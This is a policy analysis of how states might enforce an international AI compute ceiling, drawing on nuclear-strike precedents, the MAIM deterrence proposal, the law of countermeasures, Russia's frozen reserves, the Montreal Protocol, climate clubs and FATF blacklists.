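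In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached a preliminary deal to end the war. It required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, again asked for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November a senior Iranian official repeated that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

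By then inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. At the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran confused cause and effect, since the attacks had disrupted the inspections, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Both accounts are partly right. The attacks ended the inspections, and Iran has since chosen not to let them resume at the bombed sites, although the IAEA says no technical obstacle remains.

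### Strikes that states considered

Three of the four cases involved Israel's fear that a neighbour would get nuclear weapons and the fourth a wider war, so they are a narrow basis for general conclusions. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policies diverged. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of condemnation deterred them.

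Individual decisions fit the last finding less well. Fuhrmann writes that India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but held back partly because it feared condemnation, and that Bush had the same worry about al-Kibar. The United States decided against bombing nuclear sites in China in the early 1960s and in North Korea in 1994, in part because the military consequences looked too severe. The statistics describe what states do on average, so they cannot rule out that such fears decided particular cases.

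States considering a strike also looked for partners more often than one would expect, given that a strike doesn't require a coalition. Israel approached Iran about a joint attack on Iraq's programme in 1977, India hoped to attack Kahuta together with Israel, and the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it destroy a South African plant. None of these joint attacks took place. Only a state with a strong air force and good intelligence can strike alone, so most countries would have to recruit others, as they do for sanctions.

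Most attacks that did happen were part of wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) lists the two Israeli raids as the only peacetime strikes since 1941. Across 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime strikes were less effective, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. During the Gulf War, for instance, the United States did not hit some Iraqi facilities because it did not know about them.

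The two peacetime successes were also unusually easy. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their programmes in one place and relied on foreign suppliers. After the 1981 raid, France refused to help Iraq further. Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012 that a strike on Iran would achieve less, because Iran had many sites, possibly including secret ones, and enough experts of its own to rebuild. They also thought an attack unlikely, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a war, but that prediction held up less well than the first.

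States have rarely attacked a country that could hit back with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not attack. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. This matters for AI because the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Suppose that attacking one of them carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, and that the attacker valued such a war at a loss of 1,000. The expected loss of 20 would turn the gain of 13 in the earlier example into a loss of 7.

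### Self-defence and the judgement of one state

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take these words literally. Others accept that a state may act first if an attack is imminent, and cite an American formula from the 1840s that requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The United States and Britain read imminence more broadly and also consider whether the state would get another chance to defend itself effectively.

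A strike on an unfinished reactor fails the older test because no attack is imminent, and a strike on an unfinished training run would fail for the same reason. Past attacks delayed a programme most when the attacker struck long before the target was near a weapon, which is also when the legal case for striking is weakest. This conflict is sharper with AI because by the time an attack using a dangerous system was imminent, its owner would already have trained it, and destroying the data centre might achieve little. The broader reading would let a government that feared a rival's laboratory strike earlier, but it would also let the rival bomb that government's laboratories, since each could say that it was about to lose its last chance to act.

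Breaking a treaty does not by itself give other parties a right to use force. The IAEA's member states have also resolved that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear site violates the UN Charter. Some draft AI treaties provide for force, but no existing treaty gives data centres similar protection or permits attacks on them.

A strike could still enforce a rule in substance, whether or not it is legal, if the target has accepted the rule, someone other than the attacker has found a violation, and the attacks stop once the target complies. The raid on Osirak fails the second condition, because the IAEA had not found Iraq in breach. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, was acting in its own security interest. Syria had built a reactor without declaring it, but the IAEA only reached that conclusion four years after Israel's strike.

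Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 comes closest to enforcement. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material, and called on it to put this right urgently. Israel attacked the next day. The board had not found that Iran was building a bomb, and it had not asked anyone to use force. The 2026 war fits the idea of enforcement still less, since its stated aims included changing Iran's government. That war began two days after a round of talks between the United States and Iran, which the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had attended as an adviser.

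A state that attacks on its own evidence can be wrong, and the other parties cannot check that evidence before the attack. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed, while UN inspectors were still asking for more time. In an AI dispute the evidence might be a spy's report or a pattern of electricity use, and a government that wanted to hold back a commercial rival would have a motive to interpret it as a violation.

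The threat of a strike might also help inspectors, if governments believe that a clean report will protect them. A government that expects to be attacked on suspicion alone would then have a reason to let inspectors confirm that it is complying. Past strikes give governments reason to doubt that protection. Osirak was under inspection when Israel destroyed it, and the IAEA was working in Iran until the day the attacks began. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran's argument is self-serving, but another government deciding whether to reveal where its data centres are would have to take it seriously.

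### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development without any treaty. They compare the position of the leading powers to nuclear deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. They call the AI version mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state that built a vastly more powerful system would threaten its rivals with domination if it controlled the system, and endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals will therefore disable any project that threatens to get that far ahead, and because each government knows this, none will attempt one.

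The argument holds only if governments can recognise a dangerous project in time, have a means of stopping it, and are willing to accept the consequences. The means range from covert interference with a project's computers to physical attack, and the less violent ones are cheaper and less likely to start a war.

Ordinary punishment cannot deter a state that expects to win a decisive lead and so escape the penalty. In the earlier calculation with a prize of 100, cheating was worthwhile whenever the chance of winning was above 14 per cent, and heavier penalties hardly changed that threshold. MAIM addresses this weakness by using sabotage to reduce the chance of winning. An attempt that would otherwise succeed 40 per cent of the time would not be worth making if rivals could stop about two in three such attempts. MAIM also depends less on cooperation, because each superpower has its own reason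 to stop the other. But if a third country broke the rule, each superpower might wait for the other to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

The first difficulty is detection, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, and an important advance may be an idea that a few researchers keep to themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that deterrence needs red lines that rivals can monitor and have clearly announced. "Superintelligence" is a poor red line, because experts would disagree about whether a project was near it. A limit on the computation used in a training run would be better, at least until improved algorithms make smaller runs dangerous. A treaty with inspections would set the red line and provide evidence of violations, so Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may work better as a support for a treaty than as a substitute.

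*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also points out that security at the leading projects would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the systems but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt the work. A company that improves its defences against theft might unintentionally remove rival governments' assurance that they could do so. The paper also raises the question of whether governments would develop the means of sabotage fast enough and could use them repeatedly. Covert sabotage may also fail as a deterrent, because if engineers mistake it for an ordinary fault, their government never learns that it crossed a line.

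Escalation is the more serious worry. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among five ways competition over AI could cause a catastrophe. They think it especially plausible if a leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its systems to dominate the others. Even so, they allow that carefully designed deterrence might be better than a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself expects that a US crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation. Its case for MAIM is therefore that governments which foresee the escalation will not start such a programme. This argument fails if a government thinks it can finish before the others notice.

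A defender can reply that detection need not be perfect. The largest projects employ thousands of people and use as much electricity as a city, and a government can decide the risk is too great without being certain it would be caught. This is a good answer for today's training methods, but it becomes weaker as the threat of a strike changes how governments build.

### Driving programmes into hiding

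Iraq moved its programme to secret sites after 1981, and Iran had built the Fordow plant inside a mountain long before anyone bombed it. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can push a weapons programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. States with advanced programmes may respond by working harder on them.

AI developers have so far had little reason to hide. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easy to track and to attack. A government that expected strikes could bury its data centres or put them on military bases. It could also divide a training run among many small sites, if researchers find a way to train efficiently over long distances. Any of these measures would make inspection harder for every other party, including those that had opposed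 the threat of force.

Bombing could at least interrupt a training run, and the owner would need time to replace the chips. A finished system would be hard to find, like Iran's missing uranium, and even easier to move. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett doubts that a government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, even if it had.

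## What the law allows states that were not injured

International law restricts peaceful penalties as well as force, and a government may have to break its own obligations to punish a violator. Traditionally, only a state injured by a breach could do this, whereas the argument that nobody will punish assumes that every state could if it chose. Training above a compute ceiling puts everyone at some risk but may injure no state in particular, so it is unclear who would have the right to respond this way.

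### Retorsion, countermeasures and UN sanctions

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. A government needs no legal justification to expel diplomats, cut off aid or stop selling a product it never promised to sell. A countermeasure would be unlawful if the target had not broken the law first. If two countries have agreed to let each other's airlines land, a government that grounds the other's planes breaks that agreement, and needs an earlier breach by the other side to justify doing so. The UN Security Council orders sanctions under the UN Charter, which takes priority over members' other treaties.

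| | Retorsion | Countermeasure | Security Council sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otherwise unlawful? | No | Yes | Often |
| Requires an earlier breach? | No | Yes | No, a threat to peace is enough |
| Who may act? | Any state | Injured states; others disputed | All UN members |
| Must they act? | No | No | Yes |

The same embargo can be retorsion for one country and a countermeasure for another, depending on what each has promised the target. World trade rules generally forbid export bans, but governments can invoke an exception for essential security when they restrict sales of AI chips. If that exception applies, states could refuse a violator chips and computing time without relying on the law of countermeasures. They would need that law to freeze the violator's central bank reserves, suspend an aviation agreement or hack into its data centres.

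### The 2001 articles

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) set out what may follow when a state breaks international law. The Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts, had worked on the subject since the 1950s. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of them as customary law, which arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires or permits it.

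Under Article 42, a state is injured if the obligation was owed to it individually, as when a neighbour breaks a fishing agreement between the two. If the obligation was owed to a group, a member is injured when the breach specially affects it, as when illegal dumping at sea pollutes its beaches. Every other member is injured if the breach radically changes the position of all of them with respect to continuing to meet the obligation. The Commission's example is a disarmament treaty, in which each party disarms on condition that the others do.

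Under Article 48, if a treaty protects a collective interest of its parties, even parties that were not injured can demand that a violator stop and promise not to repeat the breach. They can also demand reparation, though on behalf of the injured state or whoever else the rule protects.

Articles 49 to 53 limit countermeasures. An injured state may use them only to make the violator comply and repair the damage. It must first call on the violator to do so, announce its plans and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights before then. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and their effects should be reversible as far as possible. If the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can issue binding orders, the injured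 state must suspend its countermeasures.

Countermeasures must also end once the violator has complied and made reparation. This rules out some punishments in repeated-game models. In Getting Even, for example, the year of punishment begins once the cheat has resumed following the rule, so it would be a lawful countermeasure only if the cheat still owed reparation. A penalty meant only to deter the next violator would need a basis in the treaty.

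A government that takes countermeasures after misjudging the facts becomes a violator too. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a legal analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, notes that the state taking countermeasures must prove the breach. International courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence". If a government froze another state's reserves when inspectors found unexplained chip-hours there, and the discrepancy turned out to be a record-keeping error, the government that froze the reserves could owe compensation.

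### Obligations owed to every party

In 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed a case in which Ethiopia and Liberia challenged South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia, ruling that they had no legal interest of their own in how South Africa treated the people there. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case. But four years later the court said that some obligations, such as the ban on genocide, are owed to the international community as a whole.

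In *Belgium v. Senegal*, the court applied a similar idea to the parties to a treaty. Hissène Habré, a former ruler of Chad accused of mass torture, had lived in Senegal since 1990. The Convention against Torture requires a party to prosecute such a suspect or extradite him, and Belgium sued Senegal in 2009 for doing neither. None of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the crimes. The court ruled in 2012 that Belgium could sue anyway, because all parties to the convention share an interest in compliance and any of them may demand that another comply. Senegal and the African Union then created a special court, which convicted Habré in 2016.

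In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, The Gambia accused Myanmar in 2019 of breaking the Genocide Convention in its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar replied that if any state had been specially affected it was Bangladesh, where most of the refugees had gone. In 2022 the court decided by fifteen votes to one that The Gambia could sue as a party to the convention.

These rulings make free riding less of a problem for lawsuits than for sanctions. One willing state can bring a case, and a lawsuit costs much less than an embargo. The Gambia, with fewer than three million people, also had the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which asked its 57 members to help pay for the case. But the court could hear both cases only because the conventions contain clauses sending disputes to it. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no such clause. And if the losing state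 ignores a judgment, the problem of enforcement remains.

### Whether other states may take countermeasures

The law is unsettled on whether a non-injured state that is entitled to sue may also take countermeasures. A draft of the Commission's articles from 2000 would have allowed any state to take them in response to serious breaches of obligations owed to the whole international community. Some governments, including China's, objected that powerful states would use this as a pretext. The final version, Article 54, only preserves the right of non-injured states to take "lawful measures". Supporters of collective countermeasures think this wording leaves room for them, while opponents think it covers only acts that were lawful anyway. The Commission wrote in its commentary that state practice was sparse and that it found no clearly recognised right to take such countermeasures.

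Martin Dawidowicz and other scholars have since argued that the practice was much more extensive than the Commission thought. The United States banned trade with Uganda in 1978 because of Idi Amin's killings. African states imposed an embargo on Burundi after a coup in 1996, so the practice is not only Western. In 1998 European governments grounded Yugoslavia's national airline over the repression in Kosovo. Britain had promised Yugoslavia a year's notice before ending flights, but said President Milošević had forfeited this "on moral and political grounds".

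Such cases are hard to interpret because a government that appeals to morality, as Britain did, has not claimed a legal right. *Third-party countermeasures*, a sceptical article, argues that sanctions are too ambiguous to establish a custom by themselves. A government may impose them because it thinks they break no obligation, in which case they are retorsion. To establish a right to take countermeasures, states would have to believe that they may do something otherwise unlawful in response to a breach that did not injure them. The article concludes that there is still little evidence that states believe this, even though sanctions have become more common.

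Governments have a reason to avoid openly claiming a right to punish violations that did not injure them. Norman and Trachtman interpret the belief that turns a practice into customary law as an intention to propose or accept a legal rule. On this reading, a government that claimed the right would be proposing a rule that its rivals could use too. Every state that wants violators punished would benefit from a clear right to punish them, but the first states to claim it take most of the legal risk. Each state may therefore leave the claim to others, as it does the punishment.

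The fear of abuse is also well founded. After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in 2021, the United States blocked about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves in New York. In February 2022 it set aside half for the Afghan people and left the rest subject to lawsuits by families of September 11 victims. Kamminga (2023), who thinks the law allows non-injured states to freeze an aggressor's assets, cites this case as evidence that the law needs safeguards. Most developing countries regularly vote in the UN General Assembly to condemn economic coercion by individual states, which makes it harder to argue that states in general have accepted collective countermeasures.

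States have been more explicit about cyberattacks, because a small country may be unable to respond to one without help. In 2019 Estonia became the first state to announce that non-injured states may take countermeasures in support of the victim. New Zealand has expressed some support, and Poland, Costa Rica and Ireland later accepted such countermeasures in some circumstances. France rejected Estonia's view, and Canada said in 2022 that there was not yet enough practice to support it. Most states have taken no clear position, so the question is still largely unsettled.

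CCDCOE applies the law to a hypothetical cyberattack that disrupts a country's hospitals and trains. The victim's allies may publicly blame the attacker and can usually freeze the assets of the people responsible. They are not allowed to hack the attacker's systems in return, because the attack violated only the victim's sovereignty. Collective countermeasures, if they are lawful at all, are reserved for violations of shared interests. Violating a compute ceiling meant to protect every party would meet that condition more easily.

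### Russia's frozen reserves

The freeze on Russia's central bank reserves has been the largest test of what non-injured states may do. Within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about 300 billion dollars in reserves. About 210 billion euros of that was in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for banks and governments. Ukraine was the injured state, and none of the governments that froze the money had been attacked.

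Lawyers find freezing Russia's central bank assets easier to defend than confiscating them. Kamminga considers the freeze a permissible countermeasure against serious aggression, and argues that a central bank's immunity from foreign courts does not protect it from a government's direct order. Confiscation would not qualify as a countermeasure because it is meant to be permanent. Kamminga suggests that it may still be one of Article 54's "lawful measures" if the money pays for the damage, and sees some support for this in a new Canadian law. Voetelink finds no clear legal basis for using the assets but would justify it as an extreme measure in exceptional circumstances. Others argue that governments can keep the assets frozen until Russia pays reparations, because refusing to pay is a further breach. Just Security's *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine* notes that in November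 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised that Russia was responsible for the damage.

As Russia's bonds matured, Euroclear could not pass on the proceeds, so it invested the cash and kept the earnings. The EU drew on these earnings first. In May 2024 its governments decided to use the exceptional profits for Ukraine, and the first two transfers came to 1.5 billion and 2.1 billion euros, according to *Answer given by High Representative/Vice-President Kallas on behalf of the European Commission* (Kallas, 2025).

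In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed using the cash itself for a "reparations loan" of up to 210 billion euros. KSE's *Ukraine Reparations Loan* (2025) analyses the proposal. The EU would borrow the cash from Euroclear and other institutions and lend it to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would keep its claim against Euroclear, so in theory nobody would have confiscated anything. In the *Letter to Belgian Ambassador on Frozen Russian Assets* (2025), published by Senator Bennet's office, American senators urged Belgium to agree, while their own country held only a few billion dollars of the reserves.

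Belgium refused, fearing that Russia would win compensation in court and that Belgium would have to pay most of it, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026). A claim for the roughly 185 billion euros at Euroclear would equal almost a third of Belgium's yearly national income, but only about 1 per cent of the EU's. Italy, Malta and Bulgaria also asked for alternatives. The European Central Bank had warned that using the money could make other governments reluctant to do business in the eurozone, according to Ukrinform's *Netherlands pushes renewed talks on using frozen Russian assets to support Ukraine*. On 18 December EU leaders chose to borrow 90 billion euros on the markets instead.

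The EU had at least made its freeze on Russia's reserves more secure. Until then, the freeze had needed unanimous renewal every six months, like other EU sanctions. On 12 December, according to the Swedish research institute SIEPS, the EU switched to an emergency power that needs only a qualified majority. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans transfers of the reserves to Russia and calls the ban temporary and reversible. The ban is to end when Russia stops the war, pays reparations and no longer threatens serious harm to the EU's economy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the ban was foreign policy disguised as economic policy, and that the EU's treaties therefore required unanimity.

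The EU justified the ban as protecting its own economy and did not claim a right to take countermeasures. Supporters of collective countermeasures can still point out that a countermeasure would aim to end the war and secure reparations. Even the most prominent example therefore leaves open whether the governments involved believe that such a right exists.

Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow in December 2025, and the court ordered Euroclear to pay more than 250 billion dollars in damages. Euroclear then sued in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). The central bank has also challenged the EU's regulation.

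In August 2026 the foreign ministers of Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands and Spain tried to reopen discussion of the plan to use the frozen €200 billion. The Government of the Netherlands' *Letter to Ms. Kaja Kallas* (2026) asks for options under which all EU members share the risk and none carries "a disproportionate burden". By September Germany was leading the push, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026), and Belgium insisted on a "legally watertight solution". In October the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, told parliament he was certain that the Commission would make no new proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026).

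EU leaders could not agree on the alternative either, and a summit in late November ended without a deal to lend Ukraine another 45 billion euros. Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, reports that 24 of the 27 governments supported the loan but that the guarantee behind it required all 27. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, insisted that every member take part. Slovakia's prime minister called this blackmail, and the Czech prime minister wanted more money from the EU budget first. The leaders planned to try again in mid-December. At the start of that month, Russia's reserves were still frozen, and only the profits from them had gone to Ukraine.

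Belgium said it would accept the loan if the others shared the legal risk, much as a state facing retaliation might join sanctions if the rest covered its losses. Governments that wanted the reserves used but would not guarantee Belgium against the full risk were free riding too. Legal uncertainty made the problem worse because the potential loss was enormous, hard to estimate and concentrated in one country.

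### A breach that injures no state in particular

Suppose the ten states and the eleventh are all parties to an AI treaty, and the eleventh trains a system above the ceiling but causes no harm. Under Article 48, each of the ten may demand that the eleventh stop and promise not to do it again, because the ceiling protects them all. They may also use retorsion, such as ending research partnerships or refusing to rent out computing time, unless they have promised otherwise.

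To freeze the eleventh state's reserves, the ten would have to argue either that non-injured states may take countermeasures or that the breach injured all of them. The second argument depends on why they accepted the ceiling. If each limits its own training only because its rivals do, the ceiling resembles a disarmament treaty, and a serious breach injures every party. If they accepted it because they fear losing control of larger systems, each has as much reason to respect it after the breach as before. The eleventh state could then argue that its breach had not radically changed any other state's position, particularly if it exceeded the ceiling only slightly.

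If the ten could take countermeasures, these would still have to be proportionate. Freezing all of the violator's reserves over a training run 5 per cent above the ceiling would probably be excessive, and ten penalties that are each reasonable may be excessive together. It may also be unclear when the penalties have to end. If the treaty bans only the training, the violation is over once the run is finished, although the ten could argue that the violator still has to delete the system to undo the violation. A treaty that also banned keeping or using the system would avoid this dispute, because the violation would continue until the violator deleted the system.

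The parties can settle most of these questions in advance, because Article 55 lets states agree on special rules that replace the general ones. A clause could state that any breach of the ceiling injures every party. Once inspectors have confirmed a breach, the clause could allow each party to suspend obligations listed in an annex until the violator has deleted the system and let the inspectors verify the deletion. The annex could include trade commitments between the parties and the protection of central bank reserves. By joining, each state would consent to these penalties against itself. The clause would not apply to a state that stayed outside the treaty. Such a state could train above the ceiling without breaching the treaty, so the parties could usually respond only with retorsion.

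Such a clause would permit states to punish but not oblige them to. General law comes closest to an obligation in Article 41, under which states should cooperate to end serious breaches of the most fundamental rules, such as the bans on aggression and genocide. A new compute ceiling would not be among those rules, and the Commission was unsure in 2001 whether the duty to cooperate already existed.

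Clear permission would still take away an excuse and might lower the cost of punishing. Suppose the risk of lawsuits raises each state's cost of joining sanctions from 2 to 3.5. The state that values stopping the violation at 40 gains 3.2 from its own part, so it would join only without the legal risk. The other nine gain only 0.8 each and would stay out either way.

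## Punishments that cost the punisher little

A cheaper punishment could get the nine ordinary states of the ten-state example to join in, which clearer law would not. If joining cost each of them less than 0.8 instead of 2, each would join without any pressure. Some punishments cost less than an embargo because they withhold only a narrow range of goods, earn the punisher money or are carried out by banks. If a punishment stays expensive for one state, the others can share its loss.

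### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It also bans its parties from trading in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the threat of this ban was credible because of "trade leakage". If members make fewer CFCs, factories in other countries can take over their sales, so members have their own reason to keep outsiders' CFCs out.

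According to Barrett, such sanctions make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do. Protecting the ozone layer is still a prisoner's dilemma, but staying outside the treaty becomes less attractive with every country that joins. The same can happen in the ten-state example if each state that punishes the violator also denies every non-punisher a benefit worth 0.2 and loses nothing by doing so.

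| Other states punishing | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

A state joins if it expects more than six others to punish and stays out if it expects fewer, so either all ten punish or none do. A treaty can help get all ten to punish by taking effect only once eight states have ratified it. No state then risks punishing in a small group, and once the eight are in, the last two gain by joining them. The Montreal Protocol similarly could not take effect until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

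Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but perhaps only because CFCs were cheap to give up. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting them would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars and bring it benefits worth more than a trillion, even if no other country acted. DuPont, the largest producer, promised that year to stop making CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes. If other rich countries were in a similar position, they had little reason to free ride, and there was little free riding for the trade ban to deter.

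The timing counts partly against this explanation. When governments signed the treaty, no company was yet selling a replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators, and DuPont had said it needed regulation to create a market for one. The treaty therefore helped make the substitutes cheap.

The trade ban seems to have mattered most to economies that depended on exports. Taiwan could not join the treaty but cut its CFCs anyway to avoid the restrictions. China and India, with their large home markets, stayed out until rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer countries' switch to substitutes. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties threatened to restrict its trade, and Barrett says this threat worked. But Russia also received foreign money to close its CFC factories, so the threat may not have been enough by itself. Barrett also points out that if a threatened sanction works,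 countries never have to impose it, which makes its effect hard to measure.

### Reserving AI for treaty members

An AI treaty could reserve advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models for its members. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*, the United States already uses export controls to decide which American models can be released generally and which are limited to approved users. Withholding these products costs the sellers some revenue but does not affect other trade.

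Leakage would give members a self-interested reason to exclude a violator. AI companies that keep to the ceiling could lose customers to a foreign rival that trained a better system above it, so they would press their governments to keep that rival out. But other businesses would want to use the better system. Refrigerator makers lost little by switching to a substitute for CFCs, whereas a drug company or a bank might lose a great deal if its foreign competitors had much better AI.

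Exclusion does little to a state that can supply itself. The United States and China both have leading AI companies, and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. A violator with its own industry could also supply countries that refuse to join the punishment. If this halved the loss that each punisher imposes on an outsider from 0.2 to 0.1, a state that expected all nine others to punish would get 6.3 by staying out and 6.0 by joining, which would turn the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

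Members could also withhold the results of shared research from a violator. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews seven models for new international bodies, including one for joint research and one for distributing benefits or access. But withholding safety research would be dangerous. If the violator's engineers did not know how to control a powerful system, every other country would be at greater risk. Members would do better to publish safety methods and withhold commercially valuable results.

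### Tariffs that earn the punisher money

A tariff can leave the country that imposes it better off. Suppose a foreign company sells a machine for 100. If a large importing country adds a 4 per cent tariff, the company may cut its price to 98 to keep its customers. Buyers then pay 101.92, which is 1.92 more than before, and their government collects 3.92. The country gains 2 on each machine, minus a small loss because it buys fewer machines. Small countries can't do this, because foreign companies have no need to cut prices for them.

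*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) builds a climate agreement on this effect. Each member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, and all members put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff covers all goods because most emissions come from activities whose output is hardly traded, such as generating electricity. A duty on the carbon in imports, like the one the European Union introduced for steel, cement and a few other goods in 2026, would therefore persuade few countries to join. An AI treaty would face the same choice, because a tariff on AI services alone would miss a violator that used its system at home or in its army.

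Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. He looked for a stable club, one that no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving. Without a tariff, no region joined, and a club that began with the countries bound by the Kyoto Protocol always collapsed. At a target carbon price of 25 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough for every region to join. At 50 dollars, it took a tariff of about 5 per cent to achieve nearly all the possible gains. At 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

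If all other high-income countries had joined and the target were 25 dollars, the United States, for example, would be 8.2 billion dollars a year worse off inside the club than outside without a tariff. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be 44.1 billion better off inside, because it would earn 36.7 billion from trade as a member, mainly by taxing the remaining outsiders, and lose 15.6 billion as a non-member. As more countries join, members have fewer outsiders to tax, but each outsider faces the tariff in more markets.

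The club fails at a carbon price of 100 dollars because the cost of membership rises steeply with the price, while the penalty for staying out stays the same. This is discouraging for an AI treaty. If a country exports a fifth of what it produces, a 5 per cent tariff on all its exports costs it about 1 per cent of national income, even if its companies absorb the whole tariff. A government that expected AI to make its economy grow several per cent faster, or give it a decisive lead, would accept that loss. Even a nearly complete club may not be enough for AI. In one of Nordhaus's cases, two regions stay outside and the world still gains 228 billion dollars a year, but a single country outside an AI treaty could train the system that the others fear.

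Targets can also retaliate. Nordhaus assumes that they don't, and proposes changing international trade law to forbid it. When the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, China retaliated by taxing American soybeans and other products. The US government promised American farmers up to 28 billion dollars in aid over the next two years. The economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers also paid almost all of the US tariff, because Chinese companies had hardly cut their prices. In the ten-state example, a state joins in if tariff revenue reduces its cost of punishing from 2 to 0.5, but drops out again if retaliation costs it another 0.5.

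### Lists that banks act on

Governments may not need to impose a penalty themselves if private companies avoid the violator. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its reviewers examine a country's laws and visit to see whether officials apply them. If they find serious weaknesses, the FATF may put the country on its grey list while the government carries out an agreed plan to fix them. It puts the worst cases on a blacklist, and it has asked governments to restrict dealings with Iran and North Korea.

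FATF's *grey list* (2026) says that the FATF does not call for extra checks on customers from listed countries, and that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks may still punish listed countries in these ways to protect themselves. In 2012 HSBC paid American authorities about 1.9 billion dollars over failures that had let drug cartels launder money. A large bank may decide that a few clients in a small listed country are not worth the risk of a similar penalty. The FATF's member governments pay for the reviews but give up no trade.

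Researchers disagree about how much banks react. Morse (2019) found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that the lists significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. Morse's estimates imply that listing reduced a country's cross-border bank liabilities by about 14 per cent. Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, explains that this leads to reform because the listed country's own banks lobby their government for stricter laws when foreign banks pull back.

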